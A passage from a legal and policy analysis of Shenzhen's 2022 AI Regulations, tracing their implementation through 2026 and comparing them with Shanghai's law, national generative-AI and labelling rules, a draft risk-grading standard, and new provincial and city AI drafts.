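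The 2,600 companies were probably not counted in the same way as the 1,300 reported in 2022 or the 2,200 reported in February 2025. The 2022 figure came from an industry association, and the latest one leaves out small companies. The statistical catalogue that Article 9 requires was meant to solve this problem. According to the mayor's report, value added in the AI sector grew by at least 10 percent in 2025, but this does not show whether the city was on course for 20 percent, because value added is not the same as revenue.

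The industry bureau's annual report under Article 62 is the obvious place to check such targets. The report for 2026 is due by the end of June 2027. Article 62 does not require the bureau to use the same measures every year or to explain missed targets.

Some later policies refer to the Regulations. The Qianhai Authority, which runs a development zone in the west of the city, said it issued its own AI measures partly to fulfil the Regulations' requirements. The 2026 subsidy rules repeat the definition of AI in Article 2 of the Regulations word for word, although they name the December 2024 measures as their basis.

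The link between the Regulations and the computing vouchers is weaker. Neither of the two application guides lists the Regulations as a legal basis. This is only weak evidence against their influence, because a funding guide usually cites the policy that supplies the money. But the 2024 guide cites the city's 2020 rules on innovation vouchers, so the city already had this kind of subsidy before the Regulations and extended it to AI. Hangzhou also expanded its own computing vouchers in July 2024, so a city did not need Shenzhen's law to offer them.

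Other factors could also explain the industry's growth. Huawei and Tencent were in Shenzhen long before 2022. The city is also a national pilot zone for both AI development and AI applications, and a stated aim of the action plan is to build up both zones. Districts provide their own funding as well. Longgang District pays up to 30 percent of computing costs, with a limit of 6 million yuan, and the Qianhai Authority rewards companies that increase their research spending.

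None of these figures isolates the law's effect. Measuring it would require comparing Shenzhen's growth before and after 2022 with that of similar cities without an AI law, and counting AI companies the same way throughout. Shanghai would be a poor comparison because it passed its own AI law in the same autumn. The boom that followed ChatGPT's release also complicates the comparison, because it began soon after the Regulations took effect and probably helped cities with large technology companies more than others, whatever their local laws.

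## How the governance clauses were carried out and what later rules took from them, 2022 to 2026

The governance chapter depends on the municipal AI ethics committee in Article 65 and the detailed supervision measures in Article 66, both of which the city government still had to create when the Regulations took effect.

### What Shenzhen did with its own clauses

No public record of the ethics committee has turned up. It is also unclear whether the city government has issued the supervision measures.

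The city's 2026 legislative plan offers a little evidence about the measures. According to *深圳发布2026年度立法工作计划及重大行政决策事项目录* (樊, 2026), the government intended to make nine formal rules of its own that year, including one on opening public data but none on AI risk. However, the newspaper did not name the plan's 18 reserve projects, and the city could have used a less formal kind of document or acted in an earlier year.

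Trials under Article 44 and enforcement under Article 72 would be hard to trace even if they were common. Article 44 names no authority to approve a trial, so no office has to keep a list. Article 72 leaves penalties to other laws, so a case against a company that used AI to overcharge customers would probably appear in the records under consumer law.

The city's legislature inspected how officials had carried out the Regulations. Chinese people's congresses call this a "law enforcement inspection" (执法检查), but it examines the government's work and does not punish companies. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run weekly Liaowang, quotes an official of the legislature's planning and budget committee as saying that the inspection found, to some extent, more effort going into publishing application scenarios than into putting them to use. The official said the city took up the legislature's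 recommendations in its later "AI pioneer city" policies, which include the action plan for 2025 and 2026.

This finding supports the doubts about measuring success by the number of published scenarios. The same official said that AI had produced clear results in government services, city management and the courts, but gave no figures. The official's remarks on the inspection concern only scenarios, so they do not show whether the inspectors asked about the ethics committee or the risk levels.

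No amendment to the Regulations has been found. A database copy of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' text from April 2024 marks it as in force and unamended. The city government planned to submit 13 bills to the legislature in 2026, six of them amendments, and 樊 does not list the Regulations among them. This omission is weak evidence, because the list also leaves out two laws that the legislature revised that year.

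The two were the law on smart connected cars, which the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress amended on 25 May 2026, and the city's law on small and medium-sized businesses. From 1 November 2026, the second law requires the industry authorities to give smaller firms priority, other things being equal, when they offer chances to test and demonstrate AI, according to the newspaper 南方都市报's *力挺人工智能“一人公司”社区发展* (2026). The law also supports communities of "one-person companies", whose founders run them largely with AI, by offering computing power, data and legal advice. Shenzhen has thus continued to add AI clauses to its laws, but in laws other than the 2022 Regulations.

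### Shanghai's version of the same clauses

The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress passed its *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) 23 days after Shenzhen passed its AI law. The Shanghai law covers the same subjects in slightly different terms.

| Subject | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | Assessment beforehand and risk warning (Article 66) | A list of products and services, with a compliance review (Article 65) |
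| Medium and low risk | Disclosure beforehand and tracking afterwards (Article 66) | Disclosure beforehand and control afterwards (Article 65) |
| Trials | Low-risk products that meet several conditions (Article 44) | City to "explore" regulatory sandboxes (Article 65) |
| Ethics body | Writes norms and supervises companies (Article 65) | Leads work on guidelines, assesses risks and advises (Article 66) |
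| Minor violations | General instruction to supervise in an "inclusive and prudent" way (Article 10) | Departments may list minor violations that bring no administrative penalty (Article 65) |
| Explaining algorithms that affect the public | Required (Article 71) | Encouraged (Article 16) |

Shanghai's approach to high-risk products is easier for a company to use, at least once the list exists, because the company can look up its product. In Shenzhen it would have to apply a set of criteria. But a list goes out of date quickly, which was Shenzhen's reason for keeping its law flexible. Shanghai also leaves the procedures to its city government, and Article 65 sets no deadline for them.

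The difference between "control" and "tracking" could matter for lower-risk products, because tracking lets a regulator learn what goes wrong with a product, while "control" suggests that the regulator can also step in. But Shanghai's article does not specify what control involves, and the stated purpose of its lighter rules is to promote trial use.

The two cities' ethics committees differ more. Shanghai's is a committee of experts whose six duties include assessing potential risks in fields such as health and public safety, and advising government departments. It encourages companies to set up their own ethics safeguards but does not supervise them. Shenzhen's committee must supervise companies, but the department that promotes the industry runs its office, which creates a conflict of interest. Shanghai largely avoids this conflict by giving its committee a weaker role.

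Shanghai offers companies more concrete tolerance. Its departments may draw up a list of minor violations that carry no administrative penalty, and use criticism, guidance and meetings to get companies to comply. Such a list would also be useful in Shenzhen, because the penalties companies face there come from other laws.

Article 69 of Shanghai's regulations also protects workers, barring employers that use AI in hiring, promotion or discipline from setting discriminatory conditions. Shenzhen's ban on discrimination protects "users", which may not include job applicants rejected by a company's software.

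Shenzhen and Shanghai passed their laws too close together for Shanghai to have copied much from Shenzhen's final text. Shanghai's drafters could have read Shenzhen's 2021 draft, and both cities could draw on the same national principles.

### National rules since 2023

The Regulations took effect just before China began to regulate generative AI. The first national rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since 15 August 2023, according to *人工智能的法律探究* (2024) by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. Providers whose public-facing services could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2025, providers had registered more than 700 generative models, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification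 and Grading Standard* (2026).

For these services, the national measures specify who must carry out the assessment and which authority receives the filing, both of which Article 66 left open. Unlike Shenzhen's Regulations, they also let regulators issue warnings and suspend a service when no other law provides a penalty. But they cover only generative services offered to the public. They would apply to the online shop's chatbot if it used a generative model, but usually not to a hospital's tool for marking tumours on scans.

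National rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require notices that users can see or hear, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The rules partly clarify what companies must disclose, but Article 66 calls for disclosure before an application is used, while the labels come with each piece of content.

The enforcement figures for AI are also national, and a company in Shenzhen now has far more reason to study the internet regulator's rules than Article 72. The regulator reported in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

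#### The ethics-review pilot

In May 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a pilot programme for AI ethics reviews. The programme starts in provinces that have a national pilot zone for AI applications, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Shenzhen has such a zone, so Guangdong should qualify. On 26 August the ministry said it was organising reviews in several cities, but the 新京报 article *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) does not name them.

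The pilot programme covers provincial review rules, ethics committees, service centres and a better system for reporting reviews, and aims to turn experience from the reviews into technical standards. Article 65 gives Shenzhen's committee a task but sets no procedure for it, and the pilot could supply one. A new committee under the pilot would not necessarily be the one Article 65 requires, because the notice, as Xinhua summarises it, could refer to committees inside companies and universities as well as public bodies.

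The conflict of interest in Shenzhen's arrangement remains under the pilot. The ministry promotes the AI industry nationally, as the industry bureau does in the city, and now also organises the ethics reviews.

#### The draft standard on risk levels

The most direct answer to Article 66 came on 15 July 2026, when China's cybersecurity standards committee published a draft standard for classifying and grading AI applications. Developers and operators would do the grading themselves. As China Briefing explains, they would work in two steps:

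1. They identify the types of risk from the setting in which people use the application, the task it performs, and its level of capability and autonomy.
2. They grade the application by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

The five grades are "low", "general", "relatively serious", "major" and "extraordinarily major". An application's overall grade is the strictest that applies to any one of its risks. An appendix lists risks in five areas: computer systems, information, the physical world, human cognition and ethics.

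The hospital's scan reader, for example, is used in a healthcare setting, its task is to support a doctor's decision, and a missed tumour could kill a patient. Even if the tool handled data securely and produced no harmful content, the possible physical harm could put it in one of the upper grades. The draft also makes the setting part of the grade, which fits the reading of Article 66 that one product can be low-risk in one use and high-risk in another.

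Even if the draft standard became final, someone would have to decide where "high" risk begins, because the standard has five grades and Shenzhen has three. The standard is mainly a method for sorting applications into grades, and a grade does not by itself establish what a company must do. Shenzhen's law attaches duties to risk levels but does not define the levels. The city could connect those duties to the standard's grades by adopting the standard in its own measures.

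More national standards may also limit trials under Article 44, which covers only products with no national or local standard. In August the industry ministry counted nearly 200 key AI standards, according to 新京报. Many standards cover methods or terminology and would not rule out a trial, but each new product standard makes a group of products ineligible.

### The local laws drafted in 2026

Local AI legislation increased sharply in 2026, after Shenzhen and Shanghai had passed theirs. According to Liaowang, two provinces and at least six cities had drafts under way by October. In Jiangsu, the cities of Suzhou and Wuxi had reached the same stage as Nanjing and the province itself. The table shows the latest known status of the six most relevant drafts.

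| Place | Stage in October 2026 | A notable clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guangdong Province | Public comment over; first reading expected | Support for an economy based on tokens, the units in which AI services measure use |
| Guangzhou | Third reading expected | Ban on self-driving and medical AI without an effective means of intervention |
| Jiangsu Province | First reading begun; second to follow | Explanations on request for decisions that affect a person's rights |
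| Nanjing | First reading in June; second to follow | Limited trials of technology whose risk is still uncertain |
| Hangzhou | Public comment over; first reading expected | Public bodies to publish the basic logic of algorithms that assist their decisions |
| Xiamen | Second reading on 21 October | AI specialists posted to government departments and industrial parks |

Guangdong was still asking for comments in mid-September (news site 南方网, *构建人工智能发展制度框架*, 2026). Guangzhou's consultation ran from 17 August to 18 September (羊城晚报, *广州拟为人工智能立法*, 2026), and on 17 October Liaowang still expected the third reading "soon". Xiamen moved faster, with its legislature first considering the draft on 26 August (厦门日报, *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审*, 2026) and again eight weeks later (东南网, *厦门市人大常委会审议四部法规草案*, 2026).

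#### Borrowing and resemblance

Liaowang states that the new drafts carry on the supervision model of the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws. This is the clearest evidence of borrowing, though it comes from the magazine and not the drafters. In the formula it gives, assessment and risk warning for high-risk uses come from Shenzhen, while disclosure followed by "control" for other uses is Shanghai's wording. The article also says that the drafts follow both cities in giving application scenarios their own chapter and requiring governments to publish lists regularly.

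In 2022, the Ministry of Science and Technology and five other national bodies encouraged governments to publish scenario lists. Shenzhen turned this encouragement into a legal duty later that year. A city that now writes the same duty into its law may be following Shenzhen, the national bodies or both.

Other similarities are weaker evidence of borrowing from Shenzhen. 厦门日报 reports that Xiamen's draft provides for graded and categorised supervision, and 羊城晚报 reports "inclusive and prudent" supervision in Guangzhou's. Both phrases are common in Chinese policy. 扬子晚报's *《南京市人工智能产业发展和创新应用促进条例（草案）》进入审议* (2026) describes Nanjing's draft as having 62 articles in seven chapters, one of them on safety. Shenzhen's law also has seven chapters, but so do many Chinese laws that promote an industry.

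In several places the drafts improve on Shenzhen's text:

- **Trials.** Article 44 accepts only low-risk products. Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of new technology whose risk is not yet known, which is where a trial has most to teach.
- **Explanations.** Article 71 gives no one a right to demand an explanation. Under Jiangsu's draft, affected people could ask for one in public administration, healthcare, finance and justice.
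- **Control.** Shenzhen dropped the duty to consider whether an AI system might act beyond its makers' control. Guangzhou's draft would require an effective way to intervene in uses that put people or property at risk.
- **Jobs.** Article 67 pays for research on how AI affects employment. Nanjing and Hangzhou would also require labour departments to respond, and Hangzhou's draft addresses companies that use AI as a pretext for dismissals.

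Hangzhou's approach to grading looks closer to the draft national standard than to Shenzhen's law. Dong Yulan, who heads the AI division of the city's development and reform commission, told Liaowang that the level of supervision would depend on the setting, the system's degree of intelligence and a prior risk assessment. The first two are also among the standard's three dimensions.

Of the six places in the table, only Xiamen is using a special economic zone regulation. Guangzhou, Nanjing and Hangzhou are drafting ordinary city regulations on much the same subject, which weakens the argument that Shenzhen needed its special zone legislative power to legislate on AI at all. The power did still spare Shenzhen from needing the province's approval.

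#### What a Guangdong law would mean for Shenzhen

A provincial AI law would apply in Shenzhen alongside the Regulations. The Legislation Law also gives a zone's adapted rules priority over provincial regulations. If Guangdong set a different rule for product trials, for example, Shenzhen could argue that Article 44 should prevail.

One weakness in that argument is that Shenzhen wrote its law in 2022, before there was a provincial AI law to adapt, and it is doubtful that a city can depart from a rule that does not yet exist. The legislature could settle this by amending the Regulations to state which provincial rules it had changed.

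The provincial law is less likely to conflict with the Regulations than to overlap with them, because the Regulations leave so much open. If the provincial law defined high-risk applications or set fines for skipping an assessment, companies in Shenzhen would probably have to comply, since the city has no rule on either point. The province could then complete the city's governance system without Shenzhen amending the Regulations.

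### Judgments of the law as a model

Chinese legal scholars generally treat the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws as a starting point that later developments have made outdated. Wen Yuheng, of the China University of Political Science and Law, told Liaowang that large models had not yet reached the public when the two cities legislated, and that the aim was to help the industry get established. Wen sees the similar rules in the newer drafts as a sign of consensus that national lawmakers can use. Zhang Linghan, who heads the university's institute for AI law, described the local laws as exploratory work for national legislation and said the finished laws and their effects were worth looking forward to.

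The Shenzhen official quoted in the same article went further and described a "virtuous circle" between the law and the industry, but this judgment comes from the body that wrote the law. The evidence given is that the city adopted recommendations from an inspection. This shows that the legislature followed up on its work, but not that the law caused the industry to grow.

Wang and colleagues were much less impressed by local AI rules, which they found mostly repeated existing law. The 2026 drafts partly support this finding, since Liaowang describes them as gathering national requirements on security assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling. But a right to an explanation or a duty to build in a means of intervention does more than repeat existing law.

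China Briefing's 2021 prediction that Shenzhen might shape national standards has held up only loosely. National regulators now grade AI by risk, as Shenzhen proposed to do. But the standards committee's draft uses different levels and a different method, and China Briefing places it in a line of national rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI that began in 2021. The European Commission had also already proposed grading AI by risk in its AI Act proposal of April 2021. Shenzhen's influence is easier to see in other local laws, especially in their scenario lists.

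The experts and officials in Liaowang also agreed that local law cannot settle some questions. They want national law to state that AI has no legal personality, to divide liability among those who provide, deploy and use AI, and to set rules on intellectual property in training data. Shenzhen could not legislate on liability in 2022 either, because liability is part of the basic civil system. The State Council's 2026 agenda includes speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).
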